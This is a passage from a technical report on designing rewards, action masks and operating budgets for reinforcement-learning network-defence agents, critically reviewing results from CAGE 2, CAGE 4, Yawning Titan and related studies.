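The Restore penalty in CAGE 2 also falls outside the theorem, because it depends on the agent's action. The penalty represents a real cost and is supposed to change the best policy. A designer can therefore sort the terms of a reward into real costs, which belong in the objective, and hints about progress, which should take the form of a potential. A bonus for an operator's priorities or a reward learned from people's judgements needs the same sorting.

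Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential for network defence, because the defender sees so little of the network's state. A simulator could calculate the potential from the true state, and the terms would still cancel in the sum. But because the agent observes only alerts, it would sometimes lose 1.8 points and sometimes lose none when there were no alerts, and the difference would look like noise.

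The designer could calculate the potential from the alerts instead. The agent would then lose 1.8 points when a false alert appeared and gain 2 when it disappeared, so it would get feedback about alerts rather than intruders. The best basis for the potential would be the probability that an intruder controls each machine, but estimating that is a large part of what the agent has to learn.

### Equivalent rewards can train different agents

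The theorem concerns the best policy, which PPO may not find. Dividing every reward by ten does not change the best policy. Bates and colleagues (2023) tried this on the winning CAGE 2 entry, training 15 copies for 75,000 episodes each. Against B-line, learning was slower but the final score hardly changed, at about −16 over 100 steps. Against Meander, the attacker that searches each subnet in turn, the score fell from −17 to −44.

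Multiplying every reward by ten did no harm. A third version multiplied the larger penalties by ten but kept the smallest at 0.1, and it scored −42 against Meander. The version that divided every reward by ten did just as badly despite preserving the ratios between penalties, so the changed ratios may not explain the third version's low score. The study also tried small and large bonuses for steps without a penalty, and a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations the agent could not predict, but none clearly improved on the original reward.

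This was an early attempt, and it judged agents only by the CAGE 2 score. In their 2026 study, Bates and colleagues call its results inconclusive. They also found that adding a constant to the reward at every step considerably changed their agents' performance, although it should make no difference in episodes of fixed length. The actor and the critic in their PPO software shared a limit on the size of each update. The constant moved the values the critic had to learn far from zero, and the critic's large errors used up most of that limit, so the policy could change only slightly in each update. Giving the actor and the critic separate networks and limits removed most of the effect.

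### Sparse and dense rewards compared

The CAGE 2 reward is dense, because many states and actions change the score. A sparse reward scores only a few goal states, so the designer has fewer relative weights to get wrong. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) compared dense and sparse rewards in Yawning Titan. Their 2026 ICML paper extends those experiments. Many of the figures in the two papers are identical, so the second is not an independent replication.

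The 2026 study compares five rewards.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no nodes | +1 if the attacker holds no nodes and is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every node | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
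| Dense negative | −1 for each node the attacker holds | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | As dense negative, and −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

In Yawning Titan the nodes formed a line, and the attacker entered at a fixed point. It attacked in 90 per cent of steps and always succeeded. Networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. The defender could scan or restore, and in half the experiments it could also place decoys. Bates and colleagues varied whether the attacker, the defender or a randomly chosen side moved first. For each combination they trained 25 agents with PPO and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They repeated the experiments with a second algorithm, DQN.

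They could not compare agents by reward, since each group had learned from a different one, and the reward misses nodes that the attacker takes and loses within a step. So they counted the nodes the attacker held during the step and at its end, and used the larger number as a ground-truth score:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}})$$

If the attacker takes a third node and the defender wins it back before the step ends, the score for that step is 3 rather than 2. Lower scores are better. When the attacker moves first, no defender can average below 0.9, because the attacker takes at least one node in 90 per cent of steps. Calculating the score requires knowing the true state, so it can be used in a simulator but not on a live network.

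With decoys available, the attacker held the fewest nodes against agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, averaging 2.00 across all sizes and turn orders. The average was 2.69 for the sparse positive reward, 6.21 for complex dense, 6.29 for dense negative and 10.29 for sparse negative. DQN agents also did better with the two rewards that have a positive part.

Most of the gap comes from the larger networks. With 2 nodes, the complex dense reward did slightly better than the sparse positive-negative one, with the attacker holding 0.85 nodes on average against 0.92. With 50 nodes it did far worse, at 16.06 against 6.58. The breakdown by size must contain an error, because it lists the attacker as holding 8.73 nodes in a five-node network under the complex dense reward. The published overall average of 6.21 is consistent with about 1.65 at that size, whereas 8.73 would raise the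 average to about 7.6. The sparse reward does much better overall with either figure.

Training was also more uneven than the averages show. In the 50-node network with random turn order, the attacker held an average of 26.98 nodes against the sparse positive agents, only slightly fewer than the 31.44 it held against the complex dense agents. But the best of the 25 sparse positive agents limited the attacker to 0.94 nodes, while the best complex dense agent let it hold 27.34. A builder who can train many agents and keep the best would therefore gain much more from the sparse positive reward than the averages suggest.

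In the 2025 paper, the dense reward did better than the sparse positive reward when the defender moved first and had no decoys. In a 50-node network, the attacker held 12.68 nodes on average under the sparse positive reward and 8.30 under the dense one. The dense reward also did better with 10 and 20 nodes. The attacker moved last in these runs, so a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker was idle, and it was idle one time in ten. The sparse positive agents therefore had very little reward to learn from.

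### Why rewards for total failure stop working

The sparse negative reward did badly for a related reason. In Yawning Titan, it penalises the defender only when the attacker holds every node. An untrained defender often loses the whole network and learns to avoid that. Once it can always save at least one of the ten nodes, every episode scores 0, whether the attacker holds nine nodes or none. No action then scores better or worse than average, so PPO has nothing more to learn from.

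The agents in the 2026 study got stuck this way. When the attacker moved first and decoys were available, the sparse negative agents averaged a perfect reward of 0.0 while the attacker held an average of 9.3 nodes.

The agent collects the sparse positive reward more often as it improves, because it keeps the network clean for longer. Hicks and colleagues point out that this reward works in network defence because episodes begin in the goal state, with an uncompromised network. The agent receives the reward from the start and learns to keep earning it. If training began with an intruder already spread across the network, the agent might never reach a clean state by chance.

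### Does a sparse reward lower the risk?

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce agents that perform better on average and carry less risk. They measure risk with conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst 5 per cent of cases. Their general formula averages the lowest values, which are the worst results when measuring rewards. But a high ground-truth score is bad, so the relevant measure for that score is what they call upper risk.

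In Yawning Titan the upper risk supports their conclusion. In the worst 5 per cent of cases the attacker held 2.16 nodes under the sparse positive-negative reward and 6.52 under the complex dense one. The results differ in MiniCAGE, the corrected version of CAGE 2. The averages in the table are for agents trained with PPO against B-line.

| In MiniCAGE | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard reward |
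|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised nodes per step, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised nodes per step, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker gained root on an enterprise machine, per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Times the attacker gained root on the operational server, per episode | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
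| Restores of user machines per episode | 62.93 | 62.86 | 16.31 |
| Restores of enterprise machines and the operational server per episode | 3.39 | 12.33 | 69.27 |

The sparse positive reward gives a slightly better average but a clearly worse tail. Its agents also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as agents trained on the standard reward, roughly once in every four episodes instead of once in 33. The tail was also worse with DQN, at 2.97 against 2.32. The claim of lower risk therefore holds in the abstract simulator but not in the more realistic one.

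Agents with so few root compromises can still have the worse tail because the table counts how often the attacker gained root access, so an attacker who gains it once and stays for 80 steps counts only once. Scored with the standard CAGE 2 reward, the sparse positive agents lost 1.37 points a step on average. Restores and disruptions account for about 0.69 of that. If these figures describe the same runs, the rest must come from machines the attacker kept. The median loss was only 0.97, which also suggests that a minority of very bad cases pulled the average score down.

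Bates and colleagues acknowledge the sparse agents' worse tail in an appendix. They suggest that these agents may need better-tuned training, or that the surest way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker busy there. They think no real organisation would accept that strategy, but a factory that loses money only when the operational server stops might. A builder would also want to know whether the bad cases come from a few bad agents or from occasional bad episodes of good ones, because testing can weed out bad agents but good ones would still have bad episodes.

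The study's two measures of training reliability also need careful interpretation. One measures how much an agent's reward fluctuates during training, after removing the overall trend, and in Yawning Titan it was more than ten times higher for the dense rewards. But it is measured in each reward's own units, and dense rewards ran to hundreds of points an episode while sparse ones never passed 100. An agent that has stopped learning also looks stable, and the sparse negative reward had one of the best results on this measure.

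The other measure compares the 25 agents at the end of training. It divides their average rewards by a standard deviation, then takes the interquartile range. Dense negative tied with sparse positive at 0.12, and complex dense was worst at 0.31. If the standard deviation comes from the same 25 agents, the division cancels much of the spread the measure is supposed to capture.

### How much the sparse agents disrupt the network

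Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards led to sparing use of Restore, even without a penalty for it. In MiniCAGE, however, the sparse positive agents still used it 66 times in 100 steps, compared with 86 for the standard agents. The agents differed more in which machines they restored. If restoring a laptop counts as 3 user-hours of disruption and restoring the file server as 160, as at the example firm, an episode would total about 730 user-hours under the sparse positive reward and about 11,100 under the standard one. Both totals far exceed the 10 user-hours a month that the firm allows.

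In Yawning Titan, agents trained on rewards with a positive part can be more disruptive than the complex dense agents. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on either such reward restored a node in every step, while the complex dense agents did so in 81 steps out of 100. The ground-truth score counts only the nodes the attacker holds, so constant restoring earned the best possible score. When the defender moved first and had decoys, the sparse positive agents used those instead and hardly restored anything, but only because decoys worked better.

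The agents trained on the standard reward in MiniCAGE were also weak examples of what that reward can produce. They lost 0.99 points a step, or 99 an episode, including 86 for Restores. The retrained competition winner in the 2023 study lost only 16 points an episode in total, so it cannot have restored more than 16 machines an episode on average. Bates and colleagues used default training settings for every reward and say that tuning might improve the results. Their experiments are good evidence that untuned PPO learns more easily from a sparse positive reward, but much weaker evidence that such a reward would produce the best defender a skilled team could train.

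A sparse reward can still account for disruption. *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) describes a reward that takes quality of service into account, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Another option would be to give the agent a point for each step in which no machine is compromised or out of service. A five-step Restore would then forfeit 5 points, so it would increase the total reward only if the intruder would otherwise have stayed longer than five steps. But the agent would lose as many points for a laptop being out of service as for the file server, and correcting that would bring back the relative weights that sparse rewards were meant to avoid. The alternative is to leave disruption out of the reward and limit it separately, as an operating budget does.

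## Restricting the set of actions

An action mask prevents the agent from choosing forbidden actions by setting their probability to zero, whereas a penalty in the reward only discourages them.

### How a mask works

The last layer of a policy network gives each action a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the following example, the mask forbids Restore.

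| Action | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 2.0 | 7.39 | 62.9% | 0% |
| Monitor | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23.1% | 62.2% |
| Remove | 0.5 | 1.65 | 14.0% | 37.8% |

Masking Restore reduces the total from 11.76 to 4.37, so the other two probabilities rise. Monitor remains 1.65 times as likely as Remove, because the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of permitted actions.

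Software often applies the mask by adding a large negative number to the score of each forbidden action. If the mask forbids every action, all the scores drop by the same amount and softmax still produces probabilities that sum to one, so the agent takes a forbidden action. Builders therefore need to leave a harmless action, such as waiting, available in every state.

The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent chooses Monitor and the result is one point better than average. In a basic policy-gradient update without a mask, the gradient is +0.77 for Monitor's score, −0.63 for Restore's and −0.14 for Remove's. With the mask, it is +0.38 for Monitor, −0.38 for Remove and zero for Restore. Where the mask always forbids Restore, the policy gets no feedback about that action, so Restore's score may stay high.

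PPO has to apply the same mask when it chooses actions and when it updates the policy. If the program records Monitor's masked probability of 62 per cent but the update uses the unmasked 23 per cent, the ratio $\rho$ starts at 0.37 instead of 1. This is below the usual lower clipping limit of 0.8, so if Monitor led to a worse result than expected, clipping would stop the policy from learning to avoid it.

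### Why penalties can suppress useful actions

A builder could instead let the agent attempt impossible actions and penalise each attempt. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain why this often trains worse agents. For example, a defender might be able to clean a machine only after isolating it. Early in training it would rarely isolate anything, so nearly every attempt to clean would fail and the updates would lower that action's score. Because the same network weights produce the scores in every situation, the score would also fall for isolated machines, where cleaning would work.

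Their theorem covers an agent with $n$ actions that starts with no preference among them. When the agent first reaches a state $s^*$ where action $a$ is possible, it chooses that action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $K$ adds up the downward pushes so far. With the 145 actions of CAGE 2 and $K = 3$, the chance is at most about 1 in 2,900. Rewarding the agent for varied behaviour limits the decline but slows learning. The proof assumes a simplified network, and the supporting experiments used games rather than network defence.

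### Impossible and dangerous actions

Some actions can't work, such as restoring the attacker's first machine in CAGE 2. A mask that forbids only such actions doesn't lower the best achievable performance, because a policy can do just as well without them.

A dangerous action may still be the best response available. Suppose a mask forbids the example firm's agent from restoring the file server. Each mistaken Restore it prevents saves 160 user-hours. But in an attack that only a Restore could stop, the firm loses 960 user-hours to encryption instead of 160 to the Restore, which is 800 more. The mask is therefore worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise make more than five mistaken Restores for every such attack.

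Engineers can correct the list of impossible actions whenever they find an error, but the person accountable for the agent's mistakes should approve any change to the list of dangerous actions. The two lists also need different tests. Masking impossible actions should speed up learning without lowering the best achievable reward, but masking dangerous actions may well lower it, especially if the reward leaves out the harm that the mask prevents.

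### A test on a ship's control network

Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest cyber-defence experiment on masking in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*. They simulated the propulsion and chilled-water parts of a ship's control network. The defender can contain a node, eradicate an infection, recover a node or wait. An episode ends when the attacker holds every critical node, when the defender has removed every infection, or after 50 steps.

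With advice from a security expert, they wrote a mask that forbids the agent from:

- containing or eradicating on a node that has no alert
- containing a node that it has already contained
- eradicating or recovering before containing
- recovering a critical node that is online
- acting on a node while an earlier action there is still running

In the easy setting, alerts are perfect and actions always succeed. In the hard setting, each node has a 3 per cent chance of a false alert at every step, monitoring has a 75 per cent chance of detecting an infected node, some alerts arrive up to two steps late, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail. The table gives the average reward per episode. Wilson and colleagues trained each PPO agent for 2.5 million steps and repeated the training four times.

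| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a mask | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with a mask | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |

The masked agents also learned faster. They reached their hard-setting score in under a million steps, and in the easy setting they needed fewer than 100,000 steps, compared with about a million for unmasked agents. Training first on the easy setting, then the medium, then the hard raised the hard-setting score to −0.569 without a mask and 0.137 with one.

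The hand-written rules still beat the masked agents in the easy and medium settings, so masking alone made PPO the better choice only when alerts were unreliable. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing impossible actions. Part of it may have come from the rule about alerts, which gives the agent expert advice on when to act. Containing an infected node that has raised no alert is possible and would be a good move.

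Wilson and colleagues measured reward and learning speed, but not how often the agents contained healthy equipment. They also did not test masks based on safety-critical limits, which they leave to future work.

### Writing the rules

Hand-written masks become hard to maintain as a network grows. A planning language lets the builder write each rule once for all machines. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), every action has preconditions. For example, Restore might require that the machine is on the agent's list and that no other action is running on it. A program checks the preconditions at each step and builds the mask from the results.

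*Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, by researchers at MITRE and the US National Security Agency, uses this method for networks of up to 200 machines, where the defender would otherwise have about 3,000 actions. It also replaces named targets with descriptions, such as "isolate the host that the intrusion detector flagged". This turns 200 isolation actions into one, but the agent can no longer isolate a host that the detector missed.

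The paper's tests measured quality of service as well as success against attacks. But they compared ways of choosing training tasks, so they do not show how much the masks contributed. The paper also acknowledges that a defender cannot fully observe whether an action's preconditions hold.

Another method restricts the order of actions. C-MADF, a system proposed by Zhang and colleagues, first learns from past monitoring data which events cause others. It combines this causal model with a predefined list of investigation stages to produce a graph of permitted moves between stages. For example, an agent must collect evidence before it can move from a first alert to containment. At each stage, a mask limits the agent's 18 actions to those the graph allows. A second policy, trained to avoid false alarms, challenges the agent's policy, and a person decides when the two disagree strongly.

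Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public set of labelled traffic from internet-connected devices. It wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless samples and caught 96.1 per cent of attacks. Three existing attack detectors wrongly flagged 8.4 to 11.2 per cent of harmless samples and caught 90.5 to 94.1 per cent of attacks. Without its causal model, C-MADF wrongly flagged 59.4 per cent of harmless samples, far more than any of the three detectors. This shows that C-MADF depends heavily on the causal model, but not how much a similar causal model would help another defender.

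In the test, the agent sorted recorded traffic and had no live network to disrupt, so the false-alarm rate is only a stand-in for safety. The published figures also imply that about 85 per cent of the samples were attacks. On a network where one sample in 1,000 is an attack, the same error rates would produce about 19 false alarms for every attack caught.

C-MADF also has a mathematical bound on how often it makes moves that the true causes do not support. If errors in the learned model allow such a move in at most 2 per cent of steps, a 50-step investigation will contain at most one on average. But the bound depends on the quality of the learned model, which an attacker may be able to corrupt through the historical data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list of stages makes it harder for the system to adapt to unforeseen attacks.

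### Choosing between skills

In a hierarchical policy, a top-level policy picks a skill, such as investigating or recovering, and a lower-level policy picks an action from that skill's short list. If the investigation skill contains only Monitor and Analyse, the agent cannot restore a server while that skill is active. The structure can also make learning easier, because an agent that chooses one of 13 machines and then one of 11 commands compares 13 options and then 11, instead of all 143 combinations.

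However, mistakes at the top level can last longer. If the top-level policy chooses investigation for five steps when the network needs recovery, recovery actions are unavailable for all five steps.

H-MARL Expert, which uses a hierarchy, outperformed KEEP in CAGE 4. However, Rice and colleagues compared complete defenders rather than the same defender with and without a hierarchy, so this result does not show that the hierarchy made H-MARL Expert safer.

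A behaviour tree can make the top-level choice with readable rules. At each step, a program tests the tree's conditions in order until it reaches a behaviour to run. The firm's tree might first check whether monitoring data is arriving and, if not, wait and call the administrator. If a server has an alert, the tree would activate a skill that can analyse the server and request approval to isolate it. Otherwise it would activate a skill for laptops. An auditor could read these conditions, but would still have to test the neural network inside each skill.

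*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, October 2026) describes two earlier studies that used behaviour trees to switch between learned defence policies in CAGE 2 when the attacker's behaviour changed. The paper itself uses a tree to reward and guide an attacker that learns, so its results are useful for testing defenders but are not evidence that a tree makes a defender safer.

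### Deciding only when to intervene

Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, reduce the defender's choice to two actions, "stop" and "continue". To continue is to keep watching, while each stop triggers the next response on a fixed list. The list starts with the least disruptive response, such as dropping traffic that sets off certain alerts, and ends with blocking all outside access, which cuts off legitimate users too. Because the order is fixed, the defender decides only when to act, which makes this an optimal stopping problem. The fixed number of stops also limits how many responses the defender can take.

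The defender keeps an estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose it starts at 5 per cent, and the defender then sees an alert count that is six times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. The estimate rises to 24 per cent, and a second such count raises it to 65 per cent. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategies intervene when the estimate reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the defender would intervene after the second count. The penalty for intervening when there is no intrusion is divided by the number of interventions still available. With three available, the penalty for a mistaken first intervention is a third of that for a mistaken last one.

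They trained the defender against an attacker that also learned. The attacker chooses when to start and end the intrusion, and it sees everything the defender sees. They ran the training in a simulator based on measurements from an emulated network, then tested the learned strategies on that network. Their learning algorithm outperformed an existing one on this task. Hammar's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, which includes this work, reports the percentages of client and attacker traffic blocked. The client percentage measures disruption directly, and the ship experiment has no such measure.

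### What a short list gives up

A short list of actions gives the agent more practice with each one and leaves an auditor fewer cases to check. In 2.5 million training steps, an agent that tried its actions equally often would try each one about 17,000 times if it had 145 actions, but only about 830 times if it had 3,000. Many of those attempts would come at moments when the action made no difference. In the stopping formulation, an auditor can compare the threshold for each response with the disruption that response causes.

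Hicks and colleagues warn that a very narrow or abstract set of actions can make the agent less capable than the real network requires. Suppose the firm used a stopping agent with three responses: block suspicious traffic, disconnect remote users, and close the internet connection. Ransomware that is already inside and needs no outside connection would keep running after all three. The firm would lose both its internet connection and the file server, which the agent could have saved if its actions had included isolating the server.

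Builders can look for such gaps by running the same attacks against agents with the full and the restricted lists, then examining every attack that only the restricted agent fails to stop. The attacks need to include methods that the list's designers did not plan for. Potteiger and colleagues gave the CAGE 2 attacker the ability to flood a machine's services and a stealthy exploit that monitoring detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. Defenders trained against the old attackers were vulnerable to the new strategies, and further training reduced the attackers' success. However, these defenders kept their full set of responses throughout, and retraining could not have helped if the necessary response had been missing from the list.

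### Masks based on wrong observations

A mask that depends on the state of the network can be wrong whenever monitoring is wrong. In the hard ship setting, monitoring fails to detect an infected node a quarter of the time, and without an alert the mask stops the agent from containing it. False alerts allow the agent to contain healthy nodes, and in a network of 20 nodes at least one would appear in about 46 per cent of steps. An attacker could therefore block the defence by suppressing alerts, or make disruptive actions available by forging them. Against the stealthy exploit in CAGE 2, a rule that requires an alert would initially prevent the agent from responding to nine out of ten break-ins.

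Learning the mask does not remove this problem. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to estimate which facts hold in the current state, such as which number is in each square of a Sudoku puzzle. Their method finds the most likely combination of facts consistent with known constraints and permits only actions whose preconditions hold in it. This greatly reduced violations during training across four test domains, none of them a computer network. The neural network learns from labels showing which actions led to a violation, so the agent has to commit some violations before the mask becomes reliable.

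A mask based on the most likely state can also block the better action when the state is uncertain. In the report's first worked example, restoring a server was the better choice once the probability of an intrusion passed 15 per cent. A mask that permits Restore only when the server is more likely compromised than healthy would forbid it until that probability passed 50 per cent.

*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (2026), which concerns embodied agents such as robots, suggests using a soft mask of probabilities when preconditions are learned from data. If Restore in the first table had a 20 per cent chance of being permissible, and the program multiplied its weight of 7.39 by 0.2, the agent would still choose it about 25 per cent of the time. A soft mask is therefore useful when it is uncertain whether an action would work, but it cannot enforce a prohibition.

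Strict masks are most reliable when they depend on facts the organisation controls, such as whether a server is on a protected list or whether the agent's last command is still running. Whether an intruder is present is a matter of probability, which the policy can handle better than a yes-or-no rule can.

### Running a policy without its mask

A policy trained with a mask also needs it after deployment. If the mask had always forbidden Restore in the situation in the first table, Restore's score of 2.0 would not be based on any experience of using it there. The agent would still choose Restore 63 per cent of the time if the mask failed to load. Testing without the mask can also give misleading results. Masked agents in Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a reinforcement learning library, must be evaluated with special functions, according to its documentation, because the standard ones do not evaluate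 them properly.

Zabounidis and colleagues found that policies trained with masks in games collapsed when they ran without them. Because the mask had always ruled out impossible actions, the network had not learned when each action was possible. They therefore also trained the network to predict which actions were possible, and used its predictions as the mask when the true one was unavailable. Replacing the true mask with the predicted one lowered the score only from 43.9 to 43.2. The predictions need to be most accurate for actions that are rarely possible but essential, since wrongly forbidding one can make the task impossible to finish.

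Such a predictor can replace a mask on impossible actions, where an error usually wastes a step. It is a poor substitute for a ban on dangerous actions, because a single wrong prediction could let the agent restore the file server during working hours. The software that carries out the agent's commands should therefore keep its own copy of the list of banned actions and refuse to run them. If the mask is missing, that software should allow the agent only to wait or alert the administrator.

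## Training under operating budgets

A budget, such as 50 Restores per episode, can stop an agent from overusing an action, whereas a mask can only permit or forbid it. With a budget, the builder states a limit that the organisation understands instead of guessing how many points to deduct for each Restore.

### How a budget becomes a price

The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds one or more costs to the ordinary decision process, keeps them separate from the reward and gives each a budget. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_k(\pi)$ its expected total of cost $k$ over an episode, and $B_k$ the budget for that cost. The problem is then

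$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le B_k \ \text{for every } k$$

PPO maximises a single number, so it cannot solve this directly. Lagrangian training combines the return and the limits into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - B_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier $\lambda_k$ as a learned price. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds its budget and can fall once the agent is safely within it. When $\lambda_k$ is 3 points, a Restore is worthwhile only if it improves the rest of the return by more than 3 points.

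In practice the program calculates one advantage for the reward and one for each cost, and trains the policy on

$$A = A_R - \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$$

Suppose a Restore earns 2 points more than the policy's average choice but adds one Restore to the episode's total. With no penalty on Restores, the combined advantage is +2, so PPO makes the action more probable. A penalty of 3 points per Restore lowers the combined advantage to −1, and PPO then makes the action less probable.

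After each batch of episodes, the program updates the price using the batch's average cost $\hat{J}_k$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_k - B_k)\big)$$

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applies this method to CAGE 4 with a step size $\eta$ of 0.01 and a budget of 50 Restores per episode. One unconstrained agent averaged 355.4 Restores per episode, and the most compliant agent averaged 15.5. The table shows how the penalty would change if an agent used 355.4 Restores per episode for two updates and then 15.5.

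| Update | Average Restores | Change in price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355.4 | 0.01 × (355.4 − 50) = +3.05 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 355.4 | +3.05 | 6.11 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 0.01 × (15.5 − 50) = −0.35 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 15.5 | −0.35 | 5.42 |

The price would take another 16 updates to return to zero. In the meantime the agent would avoid Restores that it could afford.

A simpler case shows where the penalty should settle. Suppose an agent has 100 chances per episode to restore a machine, with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. If each Restore carries a penalty of $\lambda$ points, the agent takes only those worth more than $\lambda$. It therefore makes $100 - 10\lambda$ Restores, and a penalty of 5 produces exactly 50. With a step size of 0.01, the penalty rises smoothly towards 5. After 25 updates it is 4.64, and the agent makes about 54 Restores. With a step size of 0.25, the penalty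 jumps to 12.5 and the agent stops restoring altogether. The penalty then falls back to zero and the agent makes 100 Restores. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so the average is exactly 50 even though no batch is close to it.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such oscillation a widely recognised problem, even with a single Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the penalty for exceeding a budget). One remedy is to update the multiplier with a PID controller, which adds a term for how far the agent is over budget and another for how fast its budget use is changing, so the multiplier can start to fall before the agent overcorrects. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation in simulated tasks.

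### A safety contract for CAGE 4

Silva sets three budgets and calls them a safety contract. An episode satisfies the contract only if the five blue agents together stay within all three.

| Budget | What counts towards it | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Every Restore | 50 |
| False positives | A Restore by an agent that sees no alert on any machine it monitors | 10 |
| Firewall changes | Every command to block or unblock traffic between zones | 20 |

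These limits are stress-test values for the simulator rather than recommendations, and the study does not test other values.

All but one of the agents learn with variants of PPO, and the exception uses an older method. IPPO trains each agent separately. MAPPO-GAT gives the critic all five agents' observations during training and represents the network as a graph. C-MAPPO-GAT adds the three penalties and a blocking rule. ACD³-GAT, the most complete design, also gives the policy the remaining amount of each budget as input, estimates what the attacker is doing and screens every action before it runs.

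The blocking rule takes effect only when a budget is used up. An agent can make the 50th Restore of an episode, but the rule blocks later ones. All five agents act at the same time, so the total can go from 49 to 54 if each of them chooses Restore.

| Defender | Episodes | Mean return | Mean return, worst 10% | Restores per episode | Episodes over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sleep | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |
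| Random actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple hand-written rule | 140 | −8,124 | −10,456 | 115.9 | 100% |
| IPPO | 600 | −4,254 | −6,299 | 314.4 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | 600 | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

All eight unconstrained learners in the study broke the downtime budget in every episode. C-MAPPO-GAT broke it in two of 600 episodes. It broke the budget 0.7 per cent of the time in two longer runs of 300 episodes each, and never in 120 episodes on unfamiliar network layouts.

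### Scoring below a defender that does nothing

C-MAPPO-GAT lost 200 points more per episode than a defender that always sleeps, and ACD³-GAT lost 1,352 more. Even random actions scored better than both.

At least part of the constrained agents' lower return comes from poor training rather than the limits. A defender that always sleeps never restores a machine or changes the firewall, so it satisfies the whole contract in every episode. It scores −6,792, so the best policy within the budgets must score at least that, and both constrained agents scored lower. Silva attributes the lower return to compliance and puts the loss at about 3,050 points for C-MAPPO-GAT, compared with the best unconstrained learner.

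The budgets cover only disruption from the defender's own actions, whereas the CAGE 4 reward mainly measures the work that users lose, whether the attacker or the defender causes the loss. By that measure, the network was worse off with C-MAPPO-GAT than with no defence, even though the agent almost always stayed within its downtime budget. A contract therefore also needs a minimum level of protection, such as the example firm's requirement to stop three-quarters of the attacks that succeed against a do-nothing policy.

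The study reports two other results in favour of the constraints, but neither shows effective defence. C-MAPPO-GAT had no "catastrophic" episodes, which Silva defines by a high average level of alerts, but neither did the sleeping defender. When an attacker learned to exploit each trained defender, MAPPO-GAT's return fell by as much as 1,147 points, compared with only 476 for C-MAPPO-GAT. If both started near their averages in the table, MAPPO-GAT would still have scored over 2,000 points better after that drop.

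The firewall budget may explain some of the losses, because unblocking traffic counts towards it just as blocking does. An agent that closes a connection with its 20th change can't reopen it, and users on both sides stay cut off until the episode ends. Silva did not test this explanation. A builder can avoid the problem by not counting actions that reverse earlier disruption.

### How far the results apply to better defenders

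Published CAGE 4 defenders score far better than any agent in the table. Rice and colleagues measured a score of −6,593 for a defender that does nothing, close to Silva's, which suggests that the two studies use a similar scale. On that scale, KEEP scored −191 and H-MARL Expert scored −131. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which introduced KEEP, reports that KEEP placed fifth overall in the competition and was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules.

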